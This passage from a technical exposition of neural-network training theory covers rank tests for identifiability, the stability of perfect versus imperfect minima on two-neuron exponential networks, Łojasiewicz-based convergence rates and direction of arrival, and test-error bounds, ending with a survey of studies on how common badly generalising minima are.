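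Rank tests are also practical for networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, t), although ReLU is not analytic. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives one test that a sample must pass to determine a deep network's parameters locally, and a slightly stricter test that guarantees the sample does so. Both require only backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a network, and matrix ranks. Determining the parameters is a stronger requirement than recovering the function, since an overparameterised network can have the right function without having unique parameters.

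For ReLU networks, full rank holds only with some probability. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) reports 100 random trials for each combination of width, input dimension and sample size, with normally distributed inputs. The width needed for full rank with high probability grew roughly linearly with the number of samples, and more slowly when the input dimension was higher. The trials used random weights rather than perfect minima, so they show how the rank behaves at the start of training.

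### The test on the idle-neuron branch

Two samples of four points show how much placement matters in the running example:

- The **triangle sample** is (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), with the last point inside the triangle formed by the others.
- The **square sample** is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

For any four points xᵢ in the plane, there are numbers pᵢ, not all zero, such that Σ pᵢ = 0 and Σ pᵢxᵢ = 0. If the points are not all on one line, the pᵢ are unique up to a common factor. In the order listed, p = (½, ¼, ¼, −1) for the triangle and p = (½, ½, −½, −½) for the square.

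At the point (ā, w̄, 0, w) of the idle-neuron branch, write u = w − w̄ for the difference between the idle neuron's input weights and the target's. Row i of the Jacobian is then e^(w̄·xᵢ) times

(1, āxᵢ, e^(u·xᵢ), 0, 0)

The factor in front does not affect the rank. The entries 1 and āxᵢ contribute rank 3, and the only combination of rows that cancels them has the weights pᵢ. The rank is therefore 4, the codimension of the branch, unless

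D(u) = Σ pᵢe^(u·xᵢ) = 0

For the triangle sample, D(u) is the weighted average of e^(u·x) over the three corners minus the value of e^(u·x) at the interior point. The exponential is strictly convex (its graph always bends upwards), so D(u) is positive for every u except zero. The triangle sample therefore passes the test at every point of the branch.

For the square sample, D(u) = cosh u₁ − cosh u₂, where cosh t = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2. D(u) is zero when u₁ = u₂ or u₁ = −u₂, so the test fails on two lines that cross at w̄ in the plane of idle weights. With the target 2e^(x₁), one point where it fails is w = (2, 1). The six-column matrix has rank 4, so the square sample is separating for w̄ and this w, but the Jacobian has rank 3.

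Imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close to these failing points, as on the exceptional lines of the unit square. On the line u₁ = u₂, the relevant exponents depend only on x₁ + x₂. This sum is either 1 or −1 at each point of the square sample, so the four equations reduce to two. The same happens on the other line.

### When the rank is full but only just

Moving the idle weights slightly off a failing line restores full rank, but the smallest singular value remains tiny. These are the values for the square sample and the target 2e^(x₁):

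| Idle weights w | Rank | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | about 10 | 0.21 |
| (2, 0.99) | 4 | about 10 | 0.004 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | about 10 | 0 |

At w = (2, 0.99), the point is recovery stable by the exact criterion, and software that counts singular values above rounding error will report rank 4. But the failing line is only about 0.007 away, and imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close to that line. A disturbance of 0.01 is therefore enough for gradient flow to end at the wrong function.

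Bona-Pellissier and colleagues distinguish identifiability, where equal outputs imply equal parameters, from *inverse stability*, where the distance between outputs bounds the distance between parameters. A sample can provide the first without the second. Near a branch, the smallest non-zero singular value s gives this bound to first order. If the outputs change by ε, the parameters can move up to ε/s off the branch. With s = 0.004, an output change of 0.001 allows a move of about 0.25.

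Almost all samples give J full rank, which makes its smallest singular value non-zero but sets no lower limit on its size. Theorems about training therefore usually need more than full rank. For instance, two nearby samples have nearly equal rows, so if every row is needed to reach the codimension, the smallest singular value shrinks in proportion to the distance between them. Madden and Thrampoulidis contrast their own result, which needs only a non-zero minor, with convergence proofs that keep the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, the square of that singular value, away from zero. Those proofs compare JJᵀ with its average over random weights and therefore need extra width.

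A small singular value suggests that a wrong solution may be near, but does not prove it. The triangle sample has no imperfect minima at any distance, as shown below, yet its smallest singular value also falls below 0.004 when the idle weights are (1.1, 0), because the idle neuron is then almost a copy of the active one. When several singular values are available, the one to check is the one whose position in decreasing order equals the codimension, because all later ones are zero on the branch.

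### Four samples on the merged branch

With four samples, neither the recovery-stability theorem nor the rank test determines whether the merged branch is stable. For exponential neurons, a direct calculation does, but it is not in Luo and colleagues' paper.

Assume ā is positive. Write v = w₁ − w₂ for the difference between the input weights, S = a₁ + a₂ for the total output weight and α = a₁/S for the first neuron's share. The network's output is then

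S·e^(w₂·x)·(1 − α + αe^(v·x))

Near the merged branch, all three factors are positive. Setting the output equal to the target at sample i and taking logarithms gives

ln S + w₂·xᵢ + ln(1 − α + αe^(v·xᵢ)) = ln ā + w̄·xᵢ

Everything except the last term on the left is a constant plus a linear function of xᵢ. Multiplying each equation by pᵢ and adding them up removes all of these terms:

Σ pᵢ ln(1 − α + αe^(v·xᵢ)) = 0

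Conversely, if this equation holds and the points are not all on one line, some choice of S and w₂ fits all four samples exactly. The four equations in six unknowns therefore reduce to one equation in α and the two coordinates of v.

For small t, ln(1 − α + αeᵗ) is αt + ½α(1 − α)t² plus terms of third order. The linear part cancels because Σ pᵢxᵢ = 0, which leaves

½α(1 − α)·vᵀAv + (terms of third order in v) = 0, where A = Σ pᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

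The 2 × 2 matrix A depends only on the sample positions, so it can be computed without knowing the target's weights. If vᵀAv has the same sign for every non-zero v, then close to the branch the only solution is v = 0, where the neurons are copies. If vᵀAv takes both signs, it changes sign on every small circle around v = 0, and so does the full expression, so there are non-zero solutions v of every small size. These solutions are imperfect minima because the two neurons have different input weights and both are active.

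(The factor α(1 − α) is zero at the two ends where one neuron is idle. Imperfect minima approach those points as well if they approach the rest of the line.)

### The triangle sample recovers the target

For the triangle sample, A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ½, so vᵀAv = v₁² + ½v₂². This is positive unless v = 0, and the merged branch is isolated from imperfect minima.

Convexity gives a much stronger conclusion. At any zero-loss setting, dividing the output by e^(w̄·x) shows that

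a₁e^(u₁·x) + a₂e^(u₂·x) = ā

at all four samples, where u₁ and u₂ now stand for the vectors w₁ − w̄ and w₂ − w̄. If both output weights are positive, the left side is convex. Its value at the interior point must be strictly below its weighted average over the corners unless u₁ and u₂ are both zero. Since all four values equal ā, both vectors are zero, and both neurons are copies of the target neuron.

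If one output weight is negative, say a₂, moving its term to the other side gives a₁e^(u₁·x) = ā + |a₂|e^(u₂·x). The logarithm of the left side is linear in x, while the logarithm of the right side is strictly convex along u₂. They can agree at all four samples only if u₂ = 0, and then u₁ = 0 too. The weights cannot both be negative, because the target is positive. If one output weight is zero, matching the target at the three corners is enough to make the other neuron equal to it.

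The triangle sample therefore has no imperfect minima anywhere, so any training run that reaches zero loss has recovered the target. Four samples are enough here, although the general theorem guarantees this for a six-parameter network only with seven or more.

The argument for positive output weights works at any width. A network of 100 exponential neurons with no negative output weights must reproduce a one-neuron target exactly if it fits these four samples. If negative weights are allowed, four samples no longer guarantee this for a network of three neurons, because even the largest branches then need five.

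### The square sample does not

For the square sample, A has diagonal entries 1 and −1, so vᵀAv = v₁² − v₂², which takes both signs. Imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close to every point of the merged branch. One family of them has a simple formula, in which x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the input and s is any non-zero number:

ā·e^(w̄·x)·cosh(s(x₁ + x₂)) / cosh s

The network produces this function when both output weights are ā/(2 cosh s) and the input weights are w̄ + s(1, 1) and w̄ − s(1, 1). On the square sample x₁ + x₂ is 1 or −1, so the two cosh factors cancel and the function equals the target at all four points for every s. As s goes to zero, the parameters approach the middle of the merged branch. Away from the sample, the function differs from the target. At (1, 1) with s = 1, for example, it is about 2.4 times the target.

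More samples do not necessarily make the merged branch stable. The family fits any number of points on the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = −1. Five such points can be separating inputs and reach the branch's threshold, yet the branch is unstable. Even separating inputs may therefore need the small perturbation that Luo and colleagues' separation result allows.

A fifth sample at the origin removes the family, because the formula gives ā/cosh s there instead of ā. It also removes every other imperfect minimum. The origin is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the convexity argument along that segment shows that every active neuron's difference from w̄ has first coordinate zero. The same argument along the segment from (0, 1) to (0, −1) shows that the second coordinate is also zero.

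### Which arrangements of four points work

If no three of the four points are on a line, either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. The triangle and the square are examples of these two cases.

If one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, three of the pᵢ have one sign and the fourth has the other. The convexity argument applies unchanged, so no imperfect minima exist. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, we can place the origin where its diagonals cross without changing A. One diagonal contributes a positive term to vᵀAv and the other a negative term, so vᵀAv takes both signs and the merged branch is unstable.

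Among four points drawn independently from a normal distribution in the plane, one lies inside the triangle of the other three with probability about 0.35, so both outcomes are common. For two exponential neurons with d input coordinates, the convexity argument needs d + 2 samples, one of them inside the simplex (the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle) formed by the rest. That number equals the threshold of the idle-neuron branch, so no smaller sample could do as well. Random points form this arrangement much less often as d grows.

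For two neurons with another smooth activation, the same expansion works near the merged branch. The weights pᵢ give way to numbers qᵢ that satisfy Σ qᵢσ(w̄·xᵢ) = 0 and Σ qᵢσ′(w̄·xᵢ)xᵢ = 0, and the matrix becomes

A = Σ qᵢσ″(w̄·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

The answer then depends on the target's input weights as well as on the sample, and the global convexity argument is no longer available.

Zhao and colleagues observed a similar dependence on the sample in experiments with two tanh neurons. They drew inputs from a standard normal distribution with five random seeds, started training from weights of scale 10⁻²⁰ and counted an error below 10⁻⁸ as recovery. With four samples, some draws allowed recovery from a range of starting points and others from none. With five, only some draws led to recovery from every small starting point. With six, training always recovered the target.

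These results are consistent with the geometric explanation but do not establish it. A draw can fail because imperfect minima surround the branch. It can also fail when the branch is separated from imperfect minima, if the path from small weights leads to one far from the branch. Computing the Jacobian's rank and the sign of vᵀAv for each draw would distinguish these two cases.

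## Where the flow ends, how fast and from which direction

A flow that starts near a branch separated from the imperfect minima learns the target, provided the flow converges. A path with falling loss could keep moving forever, for example by circling a ring of minima without settling. This cannot happen near the zero-loss set if the loss is analytic. But the flow takes far longer to reach some branches than others.

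### Why every nearby flow converges

In the 1960s the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that an analytic function cannot become flat too abruptly near a point where its gradient is zero. For the loss R near a zero-loss setting θ*, his inequality takes the form

|∇R(θ)| ≥ C·R(θ)^μ

for some constant C > 0 and some exponent μ that is at least ½ and less than 1. It holds for every θ in some neighbourhood of θ*.

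Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński, in *Proof of the gradient conjecture of R. Thom*, repeat Łojasiewicz's short argument from this inequality to convergence. The flow moves at speed |∇R|, and the loss falls at the rate |∇R|². By the chain rule,

d/dt R^(1−μ) = −(1−μ)·R^(−μ)·|∇R|² ≤ −(1−μ)C·|∇R|

The right-hand side is a constant times the speed. Integrating both sides from time t onwards shows that the path still to be travelled has length at most

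R(θ(t))^(1−μ) / ((1−μ)C)

A path of finite length converges to a single point. If the flow starts close enough to θ*, the path is shorter than the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood, so the flow cannot leave. The gradient is zero at the limit, so by the inequality the loss is zero there too.

The argument holds only if the loss is analytic; having derivatives of every order is not enough. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of Smoothness in the Gradient Conjecture*, recalls the "Mexican hat" functions, which are smooth but not analytic. On these, a gradient path can wind forever and come arbitrarily close to every point of a circle.

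The exponent μ also limits how slow the flow can be. Since dR/dt = −|∇R|² ≤ −C²R^(2μ), there are two cases:

- If μ = ½, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−C²t).
- If μ > ½, the loss is at most of order t^(−1/(2μ−1)), and the distance to the limit is at most of order t^(−(1−μ)/(2μ−1)).

### Which zero-loss points a flow can reach

Luo and colleagues also prove a converse, that every zero-loss point, perfect or imperfect, is the limit of some flow that starts elsewhere. They take a sequence of flows whose endpoints approach the chosen point θ* and trace each one back to the boundary of a small region around θ*. The points where the flows cross this boundary accumulate at some point p. The loss at p is not zero, because a flow that starts with almost no loss barely moves, and these flows all travel from the boundary to near θ*. The endpoint of a flow changes continuously with its start,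 so the flow from p ends at θ*.

Convergence to zero loss therefore does not favour the perfect minima. The one-neuron network a·e^(wx) with the single sample x = 1 and label 1 shows this. Its flow equations are da/dt = −2r·e^w and dw/dt = −2ra·e^w, where r is the error on the sample. Along any path, w − a²/2 stays constant, so the flow follows a parabola. Each parabola crosses the curve of minima a = e^(−w) exactly once, and the flow ends there.

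For example, a flow from (0, 0) ends at about (0.753, 0.284), where the learned function is about 1.76 at x = 3, while the target e^(x−1) is 7.39. Only flows that start on the parabola w = 0.932 + a²/2 reach the perfect minimum (1/e, 1), and a random starting point is off that parabola with probability one. With one sample, the starting point alone determines the function learned. Near a separated branch, the starting point still determines where on the branch the flow ends, but all these endpoints give the same function.

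### Convergence when the loss is Morse–Bott

At a zero-loss point where the Jacobian's rank equals the codimension of the set of minima, the loss is Morse–Bott. Near such a point, the flow is dy/dt = −Hy to leading order, where y is the displacement off the set and H is the Hessian restricted to directions normal to the set. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, the distance to the limit shrinks like e^(−λt) and the loss like e^(−2λt). This is called a *linear rate* because the number of correct digits grows linearly with time. It corresponds to μ = ½ in the Łojasiewicz inequality.

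Luo and colleagues show that the remaining movement along the set is much smaller, of order |y|². The path therefore meets the set at right angles, and typically along the direction in which the loss curves least.

The Hessian is 2JᵀJ, so λ = 2s², where s is the smallest non-zero singular value of the Jacobian. The rank test therefore also predicts the speed. For the square sample and the target 2e^(x₁), the idle-neuron branch has s = 0.21 at idle weights (2, 0), and the distance falls tenfold in about 27 units of time. At (2, 0.99), where s is about 0.004, the same reduction takes roughly 80,000 units. A linear rate describes how the distance eventually decays, but a small λ can make that decay too slow to be useful in practice.

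### Convergence along degenerate directions

Two one-parameter losses, R = y² and R = z⁴, show how much a degenerate direction slows the flow:

- For y², the flow is dy/dt = −2y, and the distance falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in time ln(10)/2, about 1.15. Every further factor of ten takes equally long.
- For z⁴, the flow is dz/dt = −4z³, so 1/z² grows at the constant rate 8. Falling from 0.1 to 0.01 takes (10,000 − 100)/8 = 1,237.5, and the next factor of ten takes 123,750.

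Luo and colleagues split the directions at a zero-loss point into three kinds. The Hessian is positive in *curved* directions, the loss stays constant in *flat* directions, and the remaining directions are *degenerate*. From here on, y and z stand for the curved and degenerate parts of the displacement from the limit.

The curved part adjusts quickly and the degenerate part slowly, so y soon follows z. In the loss (y − z²)² + z⁴, for example, y is drawn towards z² within a few units of time, while z itself shrinks only like t^(−1/2). By the time z is 0.01, y is about 0.0001. The general version of this argument uses a *centre manifold*, a surface y = h(z) that contains the slow motion. Because the curved directions have no first-order effect on the slow ones, h(z) is of order |z|². The gap between y and h(z) obeys a linear equation with negative eigenvalues, up to smaller terms, so it decays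 exponentially. Together these give

|y(t)| = O(|z(t)|² + e^(−βt))

where β can be any number below the smallest positive curvature λ.

If the first term dominates, the curved part becomes negligible beside the degenerate part, and the path arrives along the degenerate directions. (Luo and colleagues give this result in their text and formulas, but the reverse in a figure caption.) The first term dominates if the path is slow enough. Luo and colleagues' condition for this is that the tail length, the length of path still to come in the curved and degenerate directions, is at least a constant times e^(−νt) for some ν < λ.

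Some exceptional paths fail the condition. With R = y² + z⁴, a flow that starts at exactly z = 0 stays there and converges at a linear rate. A random start has probability zero of landing on z = 0, but if it lands close, convergence can look linear at first. From y = 0.1 and z = 0.001, the distance to the minimum drops to nearly 0.001 in little more than two units of time, but halving it from there takes about 375,000 more.

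### Rates on the two branches of the running example

The rates on the merged branch, where both neurons are copies of the target neuron, follow from a calculation that Luo and colleagues do not carry out. Close to the branch, write S = a₁ + a₂ for the total output weight, W = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)/S for the average input weights and v = w₁ − w₂ for their difference. Expanding the exponentials gives the error on sample i:

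rᵢ ≈ e^(w̄·xᵢ)·[(S − ā) + ā(W − w̄)·xᵢ + (a₁a₂/2ā)(v·xᵢ)²]

S and W have a first-order effect, and the loss is curved in the three directions they provide. The two coordinates of v enter only through their squares, so the loss is degenerate in those directions. The loss is flat in the sixth parameter, which sets how the output weight is divided between the neurons.

S and W soon settle at the values that cancel as much of the quadratic term as possible. They can cancel all of it only if (v·xᵢ)² equals a constant plus a linear function of xᵢ at every sample. This requires all the sample points to lie on one parabola or on a pair of parallel lines. The corners of a convex quadrilateral always do, but the points of the triangle sample do not, which agrees with the stability test. Five or more points in general position do not either.

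For samples that avoid these curves, and as long as neither output weight is zero, the remaining loss Q is positive and of exactly fourth degree in v. Let z be the displacement in the degenerate directions, which is proportional to v. A function of exactly fourth degree satisfies z·∇Q = 4Q, and therefore

d|z|²/dt = −2z·∇Q = −8Q

Since Q lies between two positive multiples of |z|⁴, 1/|z|² grows at a rate between two positive constants. The distance therefore shrinks like t^(−1/2) and the loss like t^(−2). The division of the output weight drifts at a speed of order |z|⁴, so at time t it has only a distance of order 1/t left to move, and it does not affect these rates.

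On the idle-neuron branch with four well-placed samples, the rank equals the codimension, and both the distance and the loss decay exponentially. The triangle sample and the target 2e^(x₁) allow a direct comparison:

| | Merged branch, both output weights 1 | Idle-neuron branch, idle weights (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at late times | about 2/√t | proportional to e^(−0.10t) |
| Loss at late times | about 0.5/t² | proportional to e^(−0.21t) |
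| Time for the distance to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 | about 39,000 | about 22 |
| Distance when the loss reaches 10⁻⁸ | about 0.024 | about 0.0004 |

If training stops at a fixed loss, the parameters are about fifty times further from their limit on the merged branch than on the idle-neuron branch (last row).

Two neurons that start with identical weights are an exception on the merged branch, because v stays at zero and the pair converges at a linear rate, like a single neuron. More generally, the starting points of fast paths to the merged branch form a four-dimensional set in the six-dimensional parameter space, with three dimensions for the curved directions and one for the position on the branch.

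For the square sample, however, Q is proportional to (v₁² − v₂²)², which is zero whenever v₁ and v₂ have equal size. To leading order, the flow keeps the product v₁v₂ constant while the difference between v₁² and v₂² shrinks to zero. A flow that starts near the merged branch with v = (0.2, 0.05) therefore ends near v = (0.1, 0.1), at an imperfect minimum. A flow reaches the target only if v₁ or v₂ is exactly zero at the start. The flow converges exponentially to the imperfect minimum, but the rate is proportional to |v|², so convergence is very slow close to the branch.

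### The direction of arrival

If a gradient path θ(t) of an analytic function converges to θ∞, the unit vector that points from θ∞ to θ(t) also converges. René Thom conjectured this, and Kurdyka and his co-authors proved it. Finite length alone does not guarantee it, because a path of finite length can spiral into its endpoint so that its direction never settles.

The proof applies Łojasiewicz's length argument a second time, to the path's projection onto a unit sphere around the endpoint. It uses a *control function*, a bounded quantity that grows quickly enough along the path to limit the length of the projection. The loss works when the motion is mostly sideways, and a power of the distance to the endpoint works when the motion is mostly towards it. For the difficult case in between, Kurdyka and colleagues use the loss divided by a suitable power of the distance, with small corrections.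 The resulting bound on the projected length holds for all paths with the same endpoint.

The theorem gives no useful rate for the direction, which can converge more slowly than any positive power of the distance to the endpoint. It covers only the direction of the line from the endpoint to the moving point. Whether the path's tangent also converges was still open in general when the theorem was published. As with convergence, smoothness alone does not guarantee a limiting direction. Gruen shows that a path on a smooth, non-analytic loss can converge to a point without one.

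Thom observed that if all terms of a function have the same degree, its gradient paths, projected onto the sphere, are gradient paths of the function restricted to the sphere. To leading order, the remaining loss Q on the merged branch is such a function, so the direction of v typically moves to a minimum of Q on the circle of possible directions.

For the triangle sample, Q is proportional to (v₁² + ½v₂²)², which is smallest along the second coordinate. Unless v₂ starts at zero, v₁ becomes proportional to v₂² and so shrinks faster, and the last visible difference between the two neurons is in their second input weights. The sample positions therefore determine both how fast the flow arrives and from which direction.

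### Rates by sample size and branch

Luo and colleagues summarise their results for networks of any width in a table. The version below corrects two misprints in the accompanying theorem. The theorem gives the sample threshold as m + (m + m₀ − r)d, but the codimension of a branch with r distinct input-weight vectors is r + (m + m₀ − r)d. It also gives the condition for slow branches as l < 2r − m − m₀, where l is the deficient number, but no branch satisfies this, and the inequality should be reversed.

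| Samples n | Branch | Distance to the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most (d + 1)m₀ | Any | Linear rate | Linear rate |
| At least the codimension | l = 2r − m − m₀ | Linear rate | Linear rate |
| At least the codimension | l > 2r − m − m₀ | Usually slower than linear | O(distance⁴ + e^(−βt)) |

The lower two rows hold for almost all points of a branch and for well-placed samples. The condition l = 2r − m − m₀ holds on the branches where the two bounds of the recovery-stability theorem coincide, such as the idle-neuron branch. On the other branches, extra copies create degenerate directions. The loss entry in the last row relates the loss to the distance, but does not by itself give a rate in time. A rate also requires the degree of the remaining loss, as in the calculation for the merged branch.

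In the top row, fast convergence is guaranteed but recovery is not. With so few samples, imperfect minima lie arbitrarily close to every perfect one, and a typical flow that starts nearby converges quickly to an imperfect minimum. The proof by Luo and colleagues extends the fast rate to n ≤ r + (r − l)d near almost all points of a branch.

More data can therefore slow training down. Near the merged branch of the running example, three samples give exponential convergence, almost always to a wrong function close to the target. Five samples make the target the only possible outcome, but the distance then falls slowly, like t^(−1/2). The extra samples remove the imperfect minima that the flow could reach through the degenerate directions and leave a very shallow valley in their place.

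### Slow convergence in other networks

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved a similar slowdown from random starting weights, without assuming that training begins near a solution. Their target is one ReLU neuron, max(0, v̄·x), and the trained network is a sum of n such neurons with all output weights fixed at 1. The loss is half the average squared error over the full distribution of normally distributed inputs, not a finite sample. Earlier work had proved exponential convergence for n = 1. For n ≥ 2, Xu and Du showed that gradient descent reduces the loss at least as fast as order T^(−3) after T steps, and that gradient flow converges no faster than this order.

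The proof follows training through three phases. The neurons first turn towards the target while they are still short. They then grow until their sum nearly matches the target, and the mismatch between the two shrinks exponentially. In the last phase, only small differences in direction between the neurons remain, and these shrink like 1/t.

For a symmetric pair of neurons, one on each side of the target at angle φ, the network is wrong mainly on inputs that activate only one of them. These inputs make up a fraction of order φ of the total, and the squared error on them is of order φ², so the loss is of order φ³. Since φ falls like 1/t, the loss falls like t^(−3). A smooth activation spreads the error over all inputs, so the loss is of order φ⁴ and falls more slowly, like t^(−2). Xu and Du cite an experiment that found the same rate with another smooth activation, the error function.

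Xu and Du proved a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent μ = 2/3. An earlier bound for a related network had μ = 1, which allows the loss to fall as slowly as 1/T. The neurons' speed could then also be of order 1/T, and because the sum of 1/T over all steps is infinite, that bound could not show that the neurons stay within a bounded distance of where the last phase began. Xu and Du therefore needed the smaller exponent to prove convergence as well as to find the rate.

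Training is exponentially fast only in the same two exceptions as before, when all the neurons start out identical or when they all point in exactly the target's direction. Random starting weights avoid both cases with probability one, and Xu and Du show that the flow pushes apart neurons that deviate from the target in nearly the same direction. Their guarantee assumes extremely small starting weights, with a scale proportional to n^(−4226), but in their experiments the slowdown appeared at a scale of 0.1 for every n ≥ 2 they tried.

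Networks with the activation t² allow a more complete answer. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, studied them with fixed output weights, again on the average loss over normally distributed inputs. If the network has at least as many neurons as the target, gradient flow from random weights recovers the target with probability one. The rate depends on how the number of neurons m, the target's number m₀ and the input dimension d compare:

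| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
| m = m₀ < d | O(e^(−4κt)) |
| m and d both larger than m₀ | O(t^(−2)) |
| m and m₀ both at least d | O(e^(−8κt)) |

Here κ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the target. The rates in the table are upper bounds, and numerical experiments by Martin and colleagues indicate that they are tight.

Such a network's function depends only on a d × d matrix formed from products of the weights. In the middle row, the network can produce more independent directions in this matrix than the target has, and the surplus ones must shrink to zero. A surplus weight of size z contributes z² to the matrix and z⁴ to the loss, which again gives the rate t^(−2). In the last row, the target uses all d directions, so extra neurons add only flat directions of the loss, and convergence is exponential even though the network may have many more neurons than the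 target.

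## Bounding the test error when the target is not recovered exactly

Near a perfect minimum that is not recovery stable, gradient flow can end at a function that differs from the target but may still approximate it closely. With the square sample, for example, a flow starting from input weights that differ by (0.2, 0.05) ends at an imperfect minimum. If it starts near the middle of the merged branch, the learned function is only about 0.4% too large at the new input (1, 1). The largest possible error depends on how far from a perfect minimum the flow starts.

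### From starting distance to test error

Suppose the flow starts at a small distance δ from a perfect minimum θ*. Both the loss and its gradient are zero at θ*, so the starting loss is at most Kδ² for some constant K. Inserting this into the Łojasiewicz bound on the path length, R^(1−μ)/((1−μ)C), gives two cases:

- If the loss is Morse–Bott, μ = ½ and the path is no longer than 2√K·δ/C, which is of order δ.
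- If the loss is quartic in some direction, as on the merged branch, μ = ¾ and the path is no longer than 4K^(1/4)·√δ/C, which is of order √δ.

For δ = 0.0001, √δ is a hundred times larger than δ, so the second guarantee is much weaker. It is also pessimistic. With the loss y² + z⁴, for example, both coordinates shrink steadily to zero, so the path is never longer than √2·δ. The bound scales as √δ because it combines the steepest possible start, where the loss is of order δ², with the slowest possible finish.

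A limit on the path length also limits the error on new inputs. For any bounded set of inputs, and for parameters near θ*, there is a constant L such that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the network's output by at most Lr. If the path has length ℓ, the flow ends within δ + ℓ of θ*, and therefore

|g(θ∞, x) − f*(x)| ≤ L(δ + ℓ)

for every input x in the set. The mean squared error on new inputs from this set is of order δ² in the Morse–Bott case and at most of order δ in the quartic case.

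The same reasoning applies near a bad minimum. If a zero-loss setting has error E at some input, a flow that starts at distance δ from it ends with an error of at least E − L(δ + ℓ) at that input. Since ℓ shrinks to zero with δ, this lower bound approaches E as the starting point approaches the minimum.

### The error along a family of perfect fits

The cosh family of imperfect minima fits the square sample exactly. Its parameter s sets how far apart the two neurons' input weights are, and as s grows from zero, the functions go from very good to useless. For ā = 2, the table gives each setting's distance from the middle of the merged branch and its relative error at two new inputs.

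| s | Distance from the perfect minimum | Error at (0, 0) | Error at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | −11% | +37% |
| 1 | 2.06 | −35% | +144% |
| 2 | 4.13 | −73% | +626% |

The training error is zero in every row, so the training loss cannot distinguish the first row from the last.

For small s, the error at (1, 1) is about 1.5s², so halving the distance to the perfect minimum divides the error by four. The general bound is only proportional to the distance. For the target 2e^(x₁), the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters has length about 6.7 at this input and the middle of the merged branch. At a distance of 0.2, the bound is therefore about 24%, while the actual error is 1.5%. The actual error is smaller because moving the two neurons' input weights in opposite directions has no first-order effect on the function.

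The inputs must be restricted to a bounded set. For example, the output of the network with s = 0.1 is 1.5% too high at (1, 1) but 274% too high at (10, 10).

### Searching for bad minima beside the training path

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, looked for badly generalising minima near the paths of ordinary training runs. To find them, they "poisoned" the loss by adding a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss. The usual loss, with weight 1 − β, is small when the network classifies the training examples correctly. The added term, with weight β, is small when the network misclassifies a further set of examples from the same distribution. A large enough network can make both terms almost zero, so that it fits the training set but misclassifies many other examples.

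They first trained a network on the swiss roll, a two-class problem with spiral-shaped classes, and saved its weights every ten passes through the data. They minimised the poisoned loss starting from each set of saved weights. These runs all reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was below 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary run fitted the training data perfectly and reached 98.5% test accuracy.

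Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs with 531,000 extra images available as poison. Two copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, started from the same weights and used the same settings apart from β. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the normally trained copy scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned copy scored 28.2%.

These experiments showed that bad solutions exist and that an optimiser can reach them from points on a normal training path. It is less clear how close the solutions lie to that path, because Huang and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, a projection that distorts distances. The solutions are not minima in the strict sense, since the cross-entropy loss approaches zero without reaching it.

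### How common bad minima are

Huang and colleagues proposed that ordinary training avoided bad minima because good ones occupy far more of the parameter space. Around each minimum, they measured how far the weights could move in 3,000 random directions before the loss exceeded 0.1, and used these distances to estimate a volume. On the house-number data, the estimated volumes around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

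That number is unreliable because the method usually underestimates volumes by millions of orders of magnitude, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025) showed in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The method averages rᴺ, where r is the distance to the edge of the region and N is the number of parameters. A few very flat directions dominate this average, and random sampling almost always misses them. When Scherlis and Belrose sampled flat directions more often, they still found smaller neighbourhoods around badly generalising networks, so the qualitative result still holds.

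But a minimum with a large volume doesn't always generalise well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the poisoning experiment to handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR10, and again found that poisoned minima usually had smaller volumes. They then took networks trained on larger, correctly labelled samples and measured their volumes using the loss on a small sample. On both image sets, these networks had smaller volumes than networks trained on the small sample alone, but much higher test accuracy. The solutions that generalise best can therefore be among the hardest to find when training on a small sample.

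Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided measuring volumes by using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The number of such networks is finite, and a random-walk method from statistical physics estimates how many of those that fit the training set have each test accuracy. For the smallest of their three architectures on MNIST, the results were:

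| Training images | Most common test accuracy among perfect fits | Test accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

With 30 images, the typical perfect fit generalises poorly and gradient descent finds a much better one. The advantage of gradient descent shrinks with more data, because most perfect fits are then reasonably good. It was also smaller at 600 images than at 30 in the five other combinations of architecture and data set. Pakman and colleagues suggest that sample size explains why earlier studies disagreed, since one that found random solutions clearly worse had used at most 32 training examples. It remains to be tested whether networks with continuous weights behave the same way.

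*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, randomly drawn solutions that fit the data generalise worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

*Rethinking generalization of classifiers in separable classes scenarios and over-parameterized regimes* (2024) bounds the average fraction of bad classifiers among those with zero training error. The theory suggests that keeping this fraction small takes much less data than excluding every bad classifier.

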